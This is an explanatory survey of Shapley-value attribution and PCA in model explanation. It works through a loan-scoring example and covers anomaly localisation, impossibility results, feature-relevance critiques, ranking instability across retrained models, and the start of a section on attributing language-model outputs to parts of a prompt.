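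*Slum Detection and Density Mapping with AlphaEarth Foundations* (2026) provides a real example of an important late component. The study trained models on principal components of numerical summaries of satellite data from 12 cities. Component 36 had the highest SHAP importance in all four models that estimated how densely slums covered an area, and in two of the four models that only detected slums.

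De Mijolla and colleagues tested recodings other than PCA. One was the Fourier transform, which splits an image into coarse and fine patterns. Like PCA with every component kept, it can be reversed exactly. It helped explain why an image classifier mistook a very slightly altered picture of a horse for a ship. The classifier had relied on fine patterns that people hardly notice. A recoding learned from handwritten digits worked less well because one of its coordinates mixed the thickness of the pen stroke with the size of the holes in the digit. De Mijolla and colleagues conclude that the quality of an explanation is limited by the representation it uses. This is a serious problem for PCA, since a typical component mixes nearly every feature.

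### Translating components back into features

An applicant who asks why the bank refused her a loan will want an explanation in terms of features such as income or debt rather than principal components. *Common Steps in Machine Learning Might Hinder The Explainability Aims in Medicine* (2024) points out that components have no units, so a model's coefficients on them have no everyday meaning. It adds that each feature's contribution is spread over several components, which makes its total effect hard to determine.

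The usual method splits each component's attribution among the features according to their loadings. The result depends on how this is done. For the person with an income of 1 and average debt, the third component has an attribution of 2 when all three components are players. Splitting this in proportion to the size of the loadings gives income and debt 1 each, although the marginal value of her debt is 0. Multiplying each loading by her value for that feature before splitting gives income 2 and debt 0, which is correct for a linear formula.

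Both rules fail for the applicant at (1, 1, 1). Her third component gets 0 because her income adds 2 and her debt subtracts 2. Dividing that 0 among the features cannot recover the 2 and the −2, so the translated values are 0, 0 and −1. An analyst can avoid this for a linear model by translating the coefficients instead of the attributions, but most black boxes have no such coefficients.

Nguyen, Phan and colleagues (2025) note in *Principal Components for Neural Network Initialization* that the loading matrix has no inverse once components are dropped, so translating attributions from components back to the original features gives only approximate values.

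Nguyen and colleagues propose moving PCA inside the neural network. The first layer of a network multiplies the inputs by a table of weights, and PCA multiplies them by a table of loadings. Their method, PCsInit, takes advantage of this:

1. It computes the principal components of the training data.
2. It uses their loadings as the starting weights of the first layer, which has no activation function.
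3. It trains the other layers while keeping the first one fixed, for 30 passes through the data in their experiments.
4. It then trains all the layers together, for another 170 passes.

The finished network takes the original features, so Kernel SHAP can attribute its output to them directly. On a dataset of heart patients with 44 features, this produced one ranked list of features for each class. Explaining the comparison network, which was trained on components, required one chart for the importance of the components and another for the features within each component. The same feature could have different values in different components.

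The advantage doesn't depend on the new training method. As Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge, a network whose first layer stays fixed performs the same as one trained on components. An analyst who already has a network trained on components can therefore treat the PCA step and the network as a single black box and run Kernel SHAP on the original features, without retraining the network or translating attributions from components to features. However, this brings back all 44 players, so the analyst loses the reduction in computation from using fewer components.

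Neither approach restores information that the model never received. If the bank's score used only the first two components, its formula would be −x₃. The applicant's features would then get Shapley values of 0, 0 and −1, which would faithfully explain that model but not the original one.

The main benefit of PCsInit is that training can adjust the first layer after step 3, so the network can recover directions that PCA discarded. On most of the datasets, PCsInit and its variants predicted better than networks trained on principal components, with clear gains when there were more features than cases. Training took longer because the first layer has to process every feature. Nguyen and colleagues warn that the method may not suit convolutional networks that process images, since PCA can lose spatial information.

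### Using PCA to choose coalitions

PCA can also reduce the number of coalitions while keeping the original features as players. In *Coalitional Strategies for Efficient Individual Prediction Explanation*, Ferrettini, Escriva and colleagues (2021) start from a "complete" method that trains a separate model on every subset of the features and computes Shapley values from the models' predictions. To save time, they train models only on subsets of features that belong to the same group. One of their ways to form groups uses PCA. For each component, it groups the feature that has the largest loading with all the others whose loadings are close enough to it, as set by a threshold.

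In their example, four features A, B, C and D have two components:

0.65D − 0.4B + 0.25C + 0.1A

0.5A + 0.3B + 0.1C − 0.1D

The first component produces the group {B, C, D} and the second produces {A, B}. The method then needs 9 of the 15 possible non-empty coalitions. For instance, it evaluates A and B together but never A and C. The example ignores the signs of the loadings, which is sensible because they are arbitrary. But the printed algorithm compares signed loadings, so reversing a component's signs could change the groups.

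A more basic problem is that PCA groups features that are correlated in the data, whereas Shapley values need coalitions of features that interact in the model. For example, PCA puts income and debt in one group and missed payments in another. If we apply these groups to the bank's formula with the penalty for combining debt and missed payments, and set absent features to 0, the applicant's values are 2, −2 and −1. They add up to −1, but her score is −4. The method misses the whole penalty because it never evaluates debt and missed payments together.

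*groupShapley* (2021) instead makes each group a single player. With the same two groups, the calculation takes only four coalitions. Income and debt together get −1.5 and missed payments get −2.5, which add up to −4. This method keeps the interactions between groups but doesn't show how to divide the −1.5 between income and debt.

Ferrettini and colleagues tested their methods on 243 datasets with at most nine features. For each dataset, they explained random forests and support vector machines, and measured how far each method's attributions were from those of the complete method. Of the four leading ways to form groups, PCA was the fastest and the least accurate, mainly because it produced many small groups. The most accurate method deliberately groups features with little correlation. Ferrettini and colleagues suggest that such groups better represent the diversity of possible explanations,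 and the missing penalty in the loan example is consistent with this. But that method also formed the largest groups and was the slowest of the four, so some of its accuracy came from evaluating more coalitions.

A fairer comparison gives each method the same share of the coalitions. With half of the coalitions, PCA took about as long as a method that evaluates only coalitions of up to three features, but its error was closer to that of the same method with coalitions of up to five.

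Kernel SHAP was very slow, taking on average 40 times as long as the complete method for support vector machines. We can infer little about larger problems from this result, because nine features have only 512 coalitions, so the complete method can train a model for each and reuse those models for every case. Kernel SHAP queries the original model on many altered inputs for each case it explains. With 30 features, the complete method would have to train more than a billion models, while ten groups of three features would need only 70. Grouping is therefore most valuable for datasets with many more features than those in the test.

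Retraining also requires the model's training data and learning algorithm, so someone who can only query a lender's model can't use the method. And a model retrained without debt may rely more on income to compensate, so its predictions show how useful debt is for learning rather than how the original model used it. The groups don't depend on the model, so an analyst could combine them with a value function that only requires queries, but the problem of missing interactions would remain.

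### PCA of a table of attributions

A bank that computes Shapley values for thousands of applicants gets a table with one row per applicant and one column per feature. PCA can summarise this table just as it summarises the original data. Shapley values have two advantages over raw features here. They depend on what the model does, and they all have the same unit as the model's output.

Under the original formula, an applicant's marginal attributions are 2x₁, −2x₂ and −x₃. The first component of the table of these attributions contrasts the attribution to income with the attribution to debt and explains 80% of the variance. It is high for applicants who gain many points for a large income and lose many for a large debt. These gains and losses cancel, so moving along the component doesn't change the score. Even in a table of attributions, the direction of greatest variance may not affect the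 model's output.

The component is still informative because it separates people who get the same score for different reasons. One applicant might have a score of 0 because everything about her is average, and another because a very high income offsets a very large debt.

While working with data scientists on a credit-scoring system, Chan, Yuan and colleagues (2020) built SUBPLEX, a tool for finding such groups. The data scientists wanted to know how their model explained different groups of customers, what it relied on once they removed dominant features, and whether irrelevant information affected its decisions. SUBPLEX applies PCA to the attributions and then runs k-means, an algorithm that divides cases into a chosen number of groups around central points.

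To test the PCA step, Chan and colleagues generated 10,000 cases in which one feature determined the outcome for the first half and another for the second. They computed attributions with LIME, which fits a simple model around each case, and added between 1,000 and 10,000 columns of random noise. K-means alone became much slower and much worse at recovering the two halves, but applying PCA first kept it accurate and made it much faster.

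The test suited PCA because the difference between the halves was the main pattern in the table and the noise was spread thinly over many columns. A small group of applicants whom the model treats unusually might contribute little variance, so PCA could remove the pattern an auditor is looking for. The test didn't use Shapley values, though the PCA step works the same way for any table of attributions.

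*Clusters in Explanation Space* (2019), which used explanations to look for subtypes of cancer, credits Lundberg and colleagues with introducing the idea of grouping cases by their Shapley values, under the name "supervised clustering". *SHAP-Based Supervised Clustering for Sample Classification and the Generalized Waterfall Plot* (2025) found two subgroups within one class of a simulated dataset. In one, the first feature was positive and the second negative, and in the other the signs were reversed. *A comparative analysis of machine learning models in SHAP analysis* (2026) forms the groups first and uses PCA only to draw them, which avoids the risk of discarding small groups. Each group appears as a path that starts at the average prediction and adds one feature's average attribution at a time. Two paths ended near each other by different routes because the model had made similar predictions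 for different reasons.

PCA can also reveal patterns in attributions that form no clear groups. In *Evolutionary Design of Interpretable Spatial Descriptors for Structure-Property Relationship Discovery* (2026), a neural network predicted a material's electrical behaviour at a point from an image of the area around it. The first component of the SHAP maps explained 37.4% of their variance, and the second only 6.8%. The analysis suggested that the network relied mainly on the material close to the point, and to a lesser extent on nearby boundaries between electrical domains.

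The study warns that a positive loading doesn't necessarily mean a positive SHAP value. One reason is that PCA subtracts each column's average. Suppose a table contains only refused applicants, and debt lowered their scores by 2 points on average. An applicant whose score fell by only 1 point because of debt has a centred value of +1, even though debt counted against her.

### Explaining an alarm

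Shapley values can explain any function of the features, including one that PCA produces. For an ordinary component, each feature's Shapley value is its loading times its centred value. For example, the applicant's first coordinate of 1.41 consists of 0.71 from income and 0.71 from debt.

Kernel PCA has no loadings, so Shapley values are more useful there. *A New Framework for Multi-Line Analysis Combined Kernel PCA and Kernel SHAP* (2026) used them on a map of the galaxy NGC 1068. The features were the strengths of radio signals from different molecules. The paper treated the formula for a kernel component as the model and used Kernel SHAP to calculate how much each molecule contributed to the component at every point on the map. Marcílio-Jr and Eler (2021), in *Explaining dimensionality reduction results using Shapley values*, used a similar approach to explain clusters that people see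 in two-dimensional plots of their data.

PCA can also detect abnormal cases. An analyst fits it to normal data, keeps the leading components and rebuilds each new case from them. The reconstruction error is the sum of the squared differences between the original features and the rebuilt ones:

e(x) = Σ (x̂ᵢ − xᵢ)²

A large error means the case doesn't follow the usual correlations, so the system raises an alarm. The next step is to find which feature caused the error.

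Suppose the bank keeps its first two components, and a clerk enters a debt of 3 for an applicant whose income and missed payments are average. PCA rebuilds her income and debt as 1.5 each. The total squared error is 4.5, compared with an average of 0.2. Income and debt each account for 2.25 of it, so the bank can't tell from their separate errors which entry is wrong. With these two components, income and debt have equal errors for every applicant.

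Takeishi (2019), in *Shapley Values of Reconstruction Errors of PCA for Explaining Anomaly Detection*, instead uses Shapley values to divide the total error among the features. He uses a conditional value function because the detector depends on correlations between features. A coalition's value is the expected error given its features, divided by the total number of features, a constant that doesn't affect their ranking. Takeishi uses a probabilistic form of PCA that models the data as Gaussian, so he can compute each coalition's value exactly from the fitted parameters. He then estimates the Shapley values by sampling random orderings of the features. He also considers refitting PCA for every coalition, but that would be slow, and it's unclear how many components to keep for small coalitions.

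In the bank's case, the expected error, not divided by the number of features, is 0.2 if we know nothing about the applicant, 0.18 if we know only her income, 0.36 if we know only her debt and 4.5 if we know both. Debt therefore gets a Shapley value of 2.24 and income gets 2.06, so the method narrowly ranks the wrong entry first.

Takeishi tested the method on data about cars sold in 2004, with 11 features such as weight, price and engine size. He fitted PCA to 300 cars and kept eight components. For each of 87 other cars, he replaced one feature at a time with that feature's highest value in the test set, which gave 957 artificial anomalies. He then repeated the test with the lowest values. The table shows how often each method ranked the altered feature first or among the top three.

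| | Highest value, first | Highest value, top three | Lowest value, first | Lowest value, top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate reconstruction errors | 31.6% | 60.5% | 27.1% | 47.1% |
| Shapley values | 48.4% | 80.1% | 48.4% | 71.0% |

Shapley values did much better, but their top-ranked answer was still wrong more than half the time. Some of these errors were unavoidable because some cars already had a value at or near the extreme and hardly changed.

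Takeishi compared features' reconstruction errors with their Shapley values on ten real anomaly datasets. For the anomalous cases, the median correlation between the two ranged from 0.66 to 0.99. It was above 0.9 on four datasets, where reconstruction error, the simpler method, would usually give a similar answer. Nobody knew which features had caused these anomalies, so the comparison can't show which method was right when they disagreed.

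Takeishi and Kawahara (2020), in *On Anomaly Interpretation via Shapley Values*, identify two weaknesses in this approach. It works only for probabilistic PCA. For other detectors, conditional distributions estimated from normal data are unreliable for abnormal cases. Their alternative fixes the features in the coalition and searches near the case being explained for values of the other features that minimize the anomaly score. This minimum score is the coalition's value.

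This works with many detectors, but it would not help the bank. If we allow large enough changes, the error can fall to 0 with either income or debt held fixed, so each gets 2.25. Setting absent features to their averages instead would assign the whole 4.5 to debt. But if the applicant's income were 2 and the clerk had wrongly entered an average debt, the same rule would assign the whole error to income. With only two correlated features, we can tell that their values are inconsistent but not which one is wrong.

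Takeishi and Kawahara altered single features in six datasets and tried to identify the altered features using four kinds of detector. Their method ranked the altered feature higher on average than Kernel SHAP did in 22 of the 24 combinations of dataset and detector. Its advantage over separate reconstruction errors for each feature was much less clear. When the detector used a neural network's reconstruction error, the separate errors did better on three datasets, worse on two and equally well on one. They think simple methods did well because the artificial changes were independent of the original data.

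A healthy feature's Shapley value can also rise as the fault in another feature grows. If the clerk enters a debt of t for the applicant with an average income, income's Shapley value under Takeishi's method is 0.24t² − 0.1, again before dividing by the number of features, so a large enough typing error in her debt will push income's Shapley value over any fixed threshold. *On Using the Shapley Value for Anomaly Localization* (Blum, Fang and Freytag, 2025) reports the same problem with a different anomaly score, in simulations of two sensors with a correlation of 0.8. When an attacker altered only the second sensor, the probability that the Shapley test flagged the first one approached 1 as the attack grew.

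Blum and colleagues compared this with a test that uses only one term of the Shapley formula, the anomaly score of a sensor considered alone. The first sensor's score doesn't depend on the second sensor, so the test's false alarm rate stayed constant. In the bank's example, the scores are 0.18 for income and 0.36 for debt, a much clearer difference than 2.06 and 2.24. When sensors are independent, the two tests always make the same decisions, so the extra computation for Shapley values has no benefit.

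Fang and Blum (2026), in *Statistical Analysis of using the Shapley Value for Sensor Anomaly Localization*, studied two Gaussian sensors and classifiers built with exact knowledge of what an attack looks like. They proved that when an attacker adds a constant to the first sensor, the Shapley test makes fewer errors about that sensor if the correlation between the sensors is close enough to 1, while the simpler single-term test makes fewer if the correlation is close enough to −1.

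## What feature attributions fail to show about a model

Even if an analyst has chosen a value function and computed the applicant's three Shapley values exactly, the applicant generally cannot infer from them which way her score would move if her income rose, or which features made no difference in her case.

### One feature, any slope

When a model has only one feature, there is only one ordering, and the Shapley value is

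φ = f(x) − the average of f

Neither term depends on the slope of the model at x, which is why the one-feature model from Kumar and colleagues could have a positive Shapley value at its maximum. The same Shapley value can occur with any slope. Suppose a bank scores people on income alone, using the formula f = x + c(x² − 1), where x is standardised income and c is a fixed number. Standardised income averages 0 and its square averages 1, so the average score is 0 whatever c is. A woman with a standardised income of 1 always scores 1, so her income always gets a Shapley value of 1. But the slope at her income is 1 + 2c, so a pay rise would raise her score if c is 0 and lower it if c is −1. In the second case, she would score 0.89 at a standardised income of 1.1.

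Shapley values can also differ between models that behave the same way near a person's data. Suppose two banks use f = x, but one adds 10 points for anyone with an income below −1. About 16% of people get the bonus, which raises that bank's average score to 1.59. The woman gets the same score from both banks, and still would after any moderate change in her income. Yet her income gets a Shapley value of 1 at the bank without the bonus and −0.59 at the bank with it.

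All these values correctly measure how far her score lies from the average, but they don't show how the score would change if her income changed slightly.

### No better than guessing

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) turns this observation into a theorem. It covers every attribution method with two properties. First, the attributions must add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output, which is the efficiency axiom. Second, if a model is a sum of one-feature functions, each feature must get the same attribution as it would if its function were the whole model. Marginal Shapley values have both properties, and so does Integrated Gradients, which follows a straight line from a reference input to the actual one and adds up each feature's effect along the way. Conditional Shapley values lack the second property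 when features are correlated, since debt can get a nonzero attribution even if the formula doesn't use it. The theorem therefore doesn't cover them in general, although the one-feature examples still apply to them.

The theorem also makes two assumptions:

- The feature can vary around the person's value, and some of the comparison data lie outside the range the user is asking about. A single training case outside that range can be enough.
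- The model comes from a family flexible enough to combine any behaviour inside the range with straight-line pieces outside it. Neural networks of reasonable size meet this condition, but linear models don't.

Bilodeau and colleagues prove this by constructing, for any behaviour near the person's value and any number, a model that behaves that way and has that number as its attribution. They can do this because the average output depends on what the model does far from that value, as with the 10-point bonus. So two models can have the same attribution even though, near the person's value, one's output rises with the feature and the other's falls.

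Suppose that a user who sees this attribution answers "falls" with probability p. The user is right about the falling model with probability p and about the rising model with probability 1 − p. These probabilities always add up to 1, so no rule for reading the attribution can guarantee a better chance of being right than tossing a coin.

The result applies to several common uses of attributions, including recourse, where a person wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to get a better outcome, and checking for spurious features, such as a watermark on an X-ray that a diagnostic model should ignore. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility rule had no effect on patients' survival. The theorem shows that this inference is unsafe. The model's gradient, in contrast, always shows whether the output changes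 in response to a small enough change in a feature.

A defender of Shapley values can reply that this is a worst case. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge that any short summary of a model will be the same for some pair of different models, but they think the important point is that the two models can differ in exactly the respect the user is asking about.

They also consider formulas of the form axⁿ − x, with a drawn at random from a bell curve. They prove that, for suitable comparison data, the sign of the attribution at x = 1 disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time. These formulas are far simpler than a neural network, so the failure doesn't require an unusual model.

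A stronger reply is that we can compare several attributions. At the bank with c = −1, the Shapley value of income is 1 at an income of 1 and 0.89 at an income of 1.1, so comparing the two shows that the score falls. If a model is a sum of one-feature functions, plotting a feature's marginal Shapley values for many people traces that feature's function exactly, apart from a constant. Interactions make the plot harder to interpret, because each value then averages over coalitions. The theorem doesn't rule out this use of Shapley values, but someone who is willing to change the woman's income and recompute her attribution could compare her two scores directly.

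Feature attributions can mislead without anyone intending it, but a developer can also deliberately build a model whose attributions mislead. Vidal and Ferry warn that explanations can be "manipulable".

### Testing attributions on trained networks

A theorem about all possible models might have little relevance to the ones that training produces. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, five of tables and three of images. For 20 test cases per dataset, they moved one feature at a time by up to 10% of its range in each direction and recorded the outputs. These outputs gave them the right answers for two tasks. For recourse, the answer was whether the output was higher on average when the feature went up or down. For spurious features, it was whether the output varied unusually strongly.

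They then tried to predict these answers from the attributions. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did about as well as guessing in almost every test. Gradients and two other methods that use only the neighbourhood of a case sometimes did much better on tabular data. On images, no method clearly beat guessing.

The recourse test by Bilodeau and colleagues is good evidence against recommending that applicants raise a feature whenever its Shapley attribution exceeds some threshold, but weaker evidence that the attributions contain no useful information. They chose this rule because published studies read attributions in this way. Under the bank's original formula, the marginal attributions are 2x₁ for income and −2x₂ for debt. Both have the same bell-shaped distribution across applicants, so no threshold can distinguish the feature that raises the score from the one that lowers it. The rule would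 fail even for this linear formula, although dividing each attribution by the feature's distance from its average would recover the weights 2 and −2 exactly.

A separate weakness of the image results is that the test was about single pixels, but the software blocked out groups of pixels because computing SHAP values for every pixel would have taken too long.

### Querying the model for a specific answer

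Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first and then running the model on inputs chosen to answer it. To test whether a feature affects the model's output, they try random values of that feature within the range of interest and conclude that it does if at least one output changes enough.

One calculation of how many queries it takes to detect whether a model reacts to a feature assumes that the output can never change faster than the input. Suppose the user wants to detect a change of more than 1% in the output when a feature changes by up to 5%. For ten features that may change together, such as ten pixels of a watermark, about 20,000 queries are enough to detect a reaction more than 90% of the time, with no false positives. For a single feature, the same formula gives five queries.

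The number of queries grows exponentially with the number of features that change together, so the method suits questions about a few features. It also requires a limit on how steep the model can be, which someone with only query access may not know. A model with a sudden jump could pass the test if none of the random values landed beyond the jump.

Many questions about a loan are narrow. For example, an applicant may want to know how raising or lowering any one feature slightly would change her score. If the model uses 30 features, she needs 61 queries, one for her current score and two for each feature. Estimating her Shapley values could take millions of queries and would not answer her question.

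### Irrelevant features that outrank relevant ones

A second criticism concerns features that make no difference to a particular prediction. *Explainability is NOT a Game* (Marques-Silva and Huang, 2023) uses logic to define them. It considers sets of features that guarantee the prediction when held at their present values, but no longer do so if any feature is dropped from the set. A feature is relevant if it belongs to at least one such set, and irrelevant otherwise.

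The smallest example comes from Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *Towards trustable SHAP scores*. In loan terms, suppose a lender asks only whether an applicant has a job and whether she has a guarantor, and all four combinations of answers are equally common:

| | No guarantor | Guarantor |
|---|---|---|
| No job | −0.5 | 1.5 |
| Job | 1 | 1 |

An applicant with both a job and a guarantor scores 1. As long as she keeps her job, she would also score 1 without the guarantor, so only her job is relevant.

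The average score is 0.75. The expected score rises to 1 if we know only that she has a job, and to 1.25 if we know only that she has a guarantor. With both known, the score is 1. Her job therefore adds 0.25 if it comes first and subtracts 0.25 if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0. The guarantor adds 0.5 if it comes first and nothing if it comes second, so its Shapley value is 0.25. The guarantor gets the whole attribution even though it is the irrelevant feature. Because the two features are independent, marginal and conditional Shapley values both give this result.

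The value function produces these numbers because it includes the scores of people without jobs. By changing those scores, the lender could give the applicant's job almost any Shapley value without changing the score of anyone who has a job.

*Explainability is Not a Game*, the published version of the argument, gives the example of a college that predicts how many extracurricular activities its students will take up. The college predicts 1 for every honours student. For other students, the prediction depends on their home and field of study. One honours student from a city who studies science has a Shapley value of 0 for honours status and −0.5 for field of study, although neither her field nor her home could have changed the prediction.

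Critics objected that such examples treat class labels as numbers, or use models with only a few possible outputs. In *The Explanation Game*, Marques-Silva, Huang and Létoffé (2025) respond with a model of two continuous features, each spread evenly between −0.5 and 1.5. When the first feature is at least 0.5, the model returns it. Otherwise the output depends on the second feature. At the input (1, 1), the first feature gets a Shapley value of 0 and the second gets 0.5, even though the model just returns the first feature there.

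The problem also arises with yes-or-no outputs. Marques-Silva and Huang describe a classifier with four binary features that outputs 1 only if the first feature is 0 and exactly one of the other three is 1. When all four are 0, the output is 0. The first feature is irrelevant here, since changing it would leave the output at 0, whereas changing any one of the others would change the output to 1. But the first feature has a Shapley value of 0.172 and the others have −0.120 each, so the irrelevant feature has the largest absolute value.

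To see how common this is, they checked all 65,534 non-constant functions of four binary features. In 61.7% of the functions, an irrelevant feature outranked a relevant one for at least one of the 16 possible inputs. In 1.9%, an irrelevant feature ranked first for at least one input. Across all individual predictions, the rates were lower, at about 10% and 0.16%. Most of these functions look nothing like a trained model, so we can't infer from these rates how often a real credit model would have the problem. *A Refutation of Shapley Values for Explainability* (2023) proves that the problem can also occur with larger numbers of binary features.

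### Two different measures?

*Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) reports the objection that Shapley values and relevance measure different things, so they need not agree. It answers by quoting Štrumbelj and Kononenko, who wrote that a feature with no influence on the prediction gets a contribution of 0. The examples contradict that statement as most people would read it.

The sentence is still true in the mathematical sense. The null player axiom holds, as it does when an unused feature receives conditional credit, because the guarantor changes the value function from 0.75 to 1.25. Having a guarantor is also associated with higher scores among the lender's applicants. The defence therefore holds for the theory but not for the usual advice on how to read the numbers, since an applicant who asks whether her guarantor helped her should be told no.

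Relevance is also limited because it gives equal weight to every possible input, including combinations that never occur, and doesn't distinguish a feature that could change a score slightly from one that could change it by 10 points.

### Value functions based on relevance

Létoffé and colleagues blame the value function and not Shapley's formula. They propose replacing the expected output with a measure of whether the output stays the same. One version gives the probability that the output stays the same when the features in the coalition keep their values and the rest vary. A stricter version is 1 if the coalition guarantees the output and 0 if it doesn't. For the applicant with a job and a guarantor, counting any change in the score as a change, the results are:

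| Features held fixed | Expected score | Probability of the same score | Score guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Job | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Guarantor | 1.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Both | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of job** | 0 | 0.5 | 1 |
| **Shapley value of guarantor** | 0.25 | 0 | 0 |

Both new versions give the guarantor 0. The paper counts scores that differ by up to 0.5 as the same, but that would make 1.5 the same as 1, so the example needs a smaller tolerance.

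The probability version is easy to add to existing software. Létoffé and colleagues tested it on six decision trees from earlier work on the problem. Ordinary SHAP ranked an irrelevant feature above a relevant one for 43 of the 112 possible inputs, while the probability version never did. But it can't help with yes-or-no classifiers, because knowing whether the output stays the same is then equivalent to knowing the output. In the classifier with four binary features, the Shapley values would only change sign, and the irrelevant feature would still have the largest value.

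The stricter version guarantees that a feature gets 0 exactly when it is irrelevant, but it discards almost all other information about the feature. Under the bank's original formula, fixing the values of any two features doesn't guarantee the applicant's score, because the third could still change it. Income, debt and missed payments therefore get 1/3 each, whatever their weights and whether they raise or lower the score. If the bank drops debt from the formula, debt gets 0, but income and missed payments get 1/2 each even though income has twice the weight. The applicant can learn from these values which features mattered, but not how much or in which direction.

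The strict version is also harder to compute. For some classifiers whose ordinary Shapley values take polynomial time, computing the strict values is NP-hard. Marques-Silva and colleagues therefore estimate them from a sample of cases. A coalition counts as a guarantee if no case in the sample matches the person on those features and has a different prediction. With precisely recorded features and a small sample, few cases will match, so a coalition can pass this test without guaranteeing the prediction.

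They compared the resulting rankings with SHAP's on ten tabular datasets and a set of handwritten digits, concentrating on the top five features, and found essentially no correlation. They present this as further evidence against SHAP. But the two methods use different value functions, so we can't tell from their disagreement alone which ranking is more useful.

### Rankings that change with retraining

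Lenders retrain their models, and training usually involves some randomness, such as the choice of starting weights. Vidal and Ferry describe what statisticians call the Rashomon effect, where many models can predict almost equally well while relying on different features. This is especially likely when two features are collinear, since a model can use either one in place of the other.

Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, prove that no ranking of collinear features can have all three of these properties:

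- **Faithful:** if a model gives one feature a larger attribution than another, the ranking puts that feature higher.
- **Stable:** the ranking is the same for every model that training might produce.
- **Complete:** the ranking puts every pair of features in order, with no ties.

For the proof, suppose again that the bank's form records both annual and monthly income. One training run produces a model that relies mostly on annual income, and another produces one that relies mostly on monthly income. A complete ranking has to place one of these features above the other, say annual income above monthly income. If the ranking is stable, this order is the same for both models. But then the ranking isn't faithful to the second model, in which monthly income has the larger attribution.

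The argument requires only two models that rank the same pair of features in opposite orders. It doesn't depend on anything specific to Shapley values or on the features being correlated, although collinearity makes such models easy to find. Caraker and colleagues show that these models must exist if the two features are interchangeable and the training method is random, with no built-in preference between them. A training method that always produces the same model, or always prefers the feature listed first, avoids the problem by choosing between the features arbitrarily.

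How much the attributions of two correlated features differ depends on the type of model. Gradient boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the remaining errors, so the feature chosen first takes most of the signal that the two share. In an idealised analysis, its attribution is 1/(1 − ρ²) times the other's, where ρ is their correlation. For a correlation of 0.9 this gives 5.3, but in experiments that counted how often trees used each feature, the ratio was only 2.0 for trees with a single split and 1.3 for trees of depth 3. The lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly 0, tends to keep one feature and drop the other. Random forests train their trees independently, so the two attributions end up nearly equal. Their order can still flip, but a reader can see from the values that the order means little.

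Caraker and colleagues found unstable attributions in 68% of the 77 public datasets they surveyed. They consider this a low estimate, because the survey had limited power to detect instability. The figure counts datasets, so it doesn't mean that 68% of comparisons between features are unreliable.

### Averaging over many models

Since the three properties can't all hold, Caraker and colleagues propose giving up completeness. Their method, DASH, trains at least 25 models with different random seeds, computes each feature's mean absolute SHAP value in every model, and averages the results. If the difference between two features' averages is too small compared with its variation across models, DASH reports a tie.

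The test of DASH used simulated data with groups of correlated features. The flip rate in the table is how often repeating the procedure reversed the order of two features in the same group.

| Method | Flip rate, correlation 0.5 | Flip rate, correlation 0.9 | Pairs ranked |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model | 16.0% | 18.7% | all |
| One model, resampled SHAP estimates | 16.2% | 18.8% | all |
| DASH with 25 models | 3.8% | 3.7% | all |
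| Ranking only pairs whose confidence intervals don't overlap | 0.2% | 3.1% | about 55% |

Resampling didn't help because the instability comes from the models, not from errors in estimating their Shapley values. Even for one model, the flip rate was well below the 50% that Caraker and colleagues derive for interchangeable features.

They also state that 25 models bring the flip rate below 1%, which is more optimistic than their own table. The number required depends on the pair. To keep the flip rate at 5%, it is about

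M = 2.71 × (σ/Δ)²

where Δ is the true difference in average importance between the two features and σ is how much that difference varies from model to model. If Δ is a third of σ, 25 models are enough. In a breast cancer dataset, the perimeter and area of cell nuclei had a difference of only about 0.15σ, for which the formula gives 120 models. With 25 models, their order still flipped 29.8% of the time. If the true difference is 0, no number of models can settle the order, and a tie is the right answer.

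Caraker and colleagues say their theorem is "not a criticism of SHAP", which correctly computes the values for each model. They distinguish between explaining one trained model and explaining what models of that kind tend to learn from the data. DASH is designed for the second purpose. If the model used to refuse an applicant relied on annual income alone, averaging over 25 models might give annual and monthly income equal importance, which would be false for that model. The applicant's explanation should come from the model used to refuse her, even if retraining it would change the explanation. A bank that wants to know which features generally matter for predicting repayment has more reason to use the average.

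A letter giving the main reason for refusing a loan is a harder case. Caraker and colleagues describe a lender whose model uses income and the ratio of debt to income, and whose top-ranked feature can change with the random seed. Each letter could accurately describe its model, but the reason it gives would depend partly on chance. I think the lender should then report the two features together, since choosing one would suggest a distinction that the data don't support.

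Someone outside the bank can't use DASH because they can't retrain the bank's model. They can still check which features are strongly correlated in their own data and calculate one Shapley value for each group of correlated features. The group can be stable even when the order within it isn't, as with principal components that have nearly equal eigenvalues.

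## Both methods applied to language models

A language model continues text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Shapley values can divide credit for its answer among the parts of the prompt, but a prompt usually has far more parts than a loan form has features. PCA needs a table of numbers, so analysts apply it to the numbers a model computes internally or to numerical summaries of its answers.

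### Treating text as a set of features

Suppose the bank gives a language model an applicant's letter and asks whether to approve her loan. To explain the answer with Shapley values, an analyst first chooses the players, which can be words, sentences or whole documents that a search system added to the prompt.

Shapley values divide up a number, so the analyst also has to express the model's answer as a number, usually the log-probability of the original answer. The analyst hides part of the prompt and recalculates this log-probability without generating a new answer. If the probability of "refuse" is 0.8 with the full letter and 0.2 without the sentence about debt, the log-probability falls from −0.22 to −1.61. For an answer of several tokens, the analyst adds the log-probabilities of the tokens.

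If a service returns only text, the analyst can measure how similar each new answer is to the original. But language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same coalition can get a different value on every run. *llmSHAP* (2025) recommends storing the result for each coalition and reusing it, which guarantees that the Shapley axioms hold. The axioms then hold for a value function that depends partly on chance. Averaging several answers per coalition reduces the noise but takes more queries.

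Hiding text creates odd inputs, much as drawing debt independently of income does. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) replaces hidden words with a placeholder token, which leaves gaps in the sentences. Deleting the words can be worse. Removing "never" from the paper's example, "Her acting never fails to impress", leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning.

In the same sentence, a single number per word can hide how the words interact. Suppose a model scores how positive the sentence is, and the score is 0 with both "never" and "fails" hidden, −2 with only one of them visible and 2 with both visible. Each word lowers the score by 2 if it is added first and raises it by 4 if it is added second, so each has a Shapley value of 1. Both words therefore look mildly positive, although either one alone makes the score negative.

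### Queries for a prompt of 1,000 tokens

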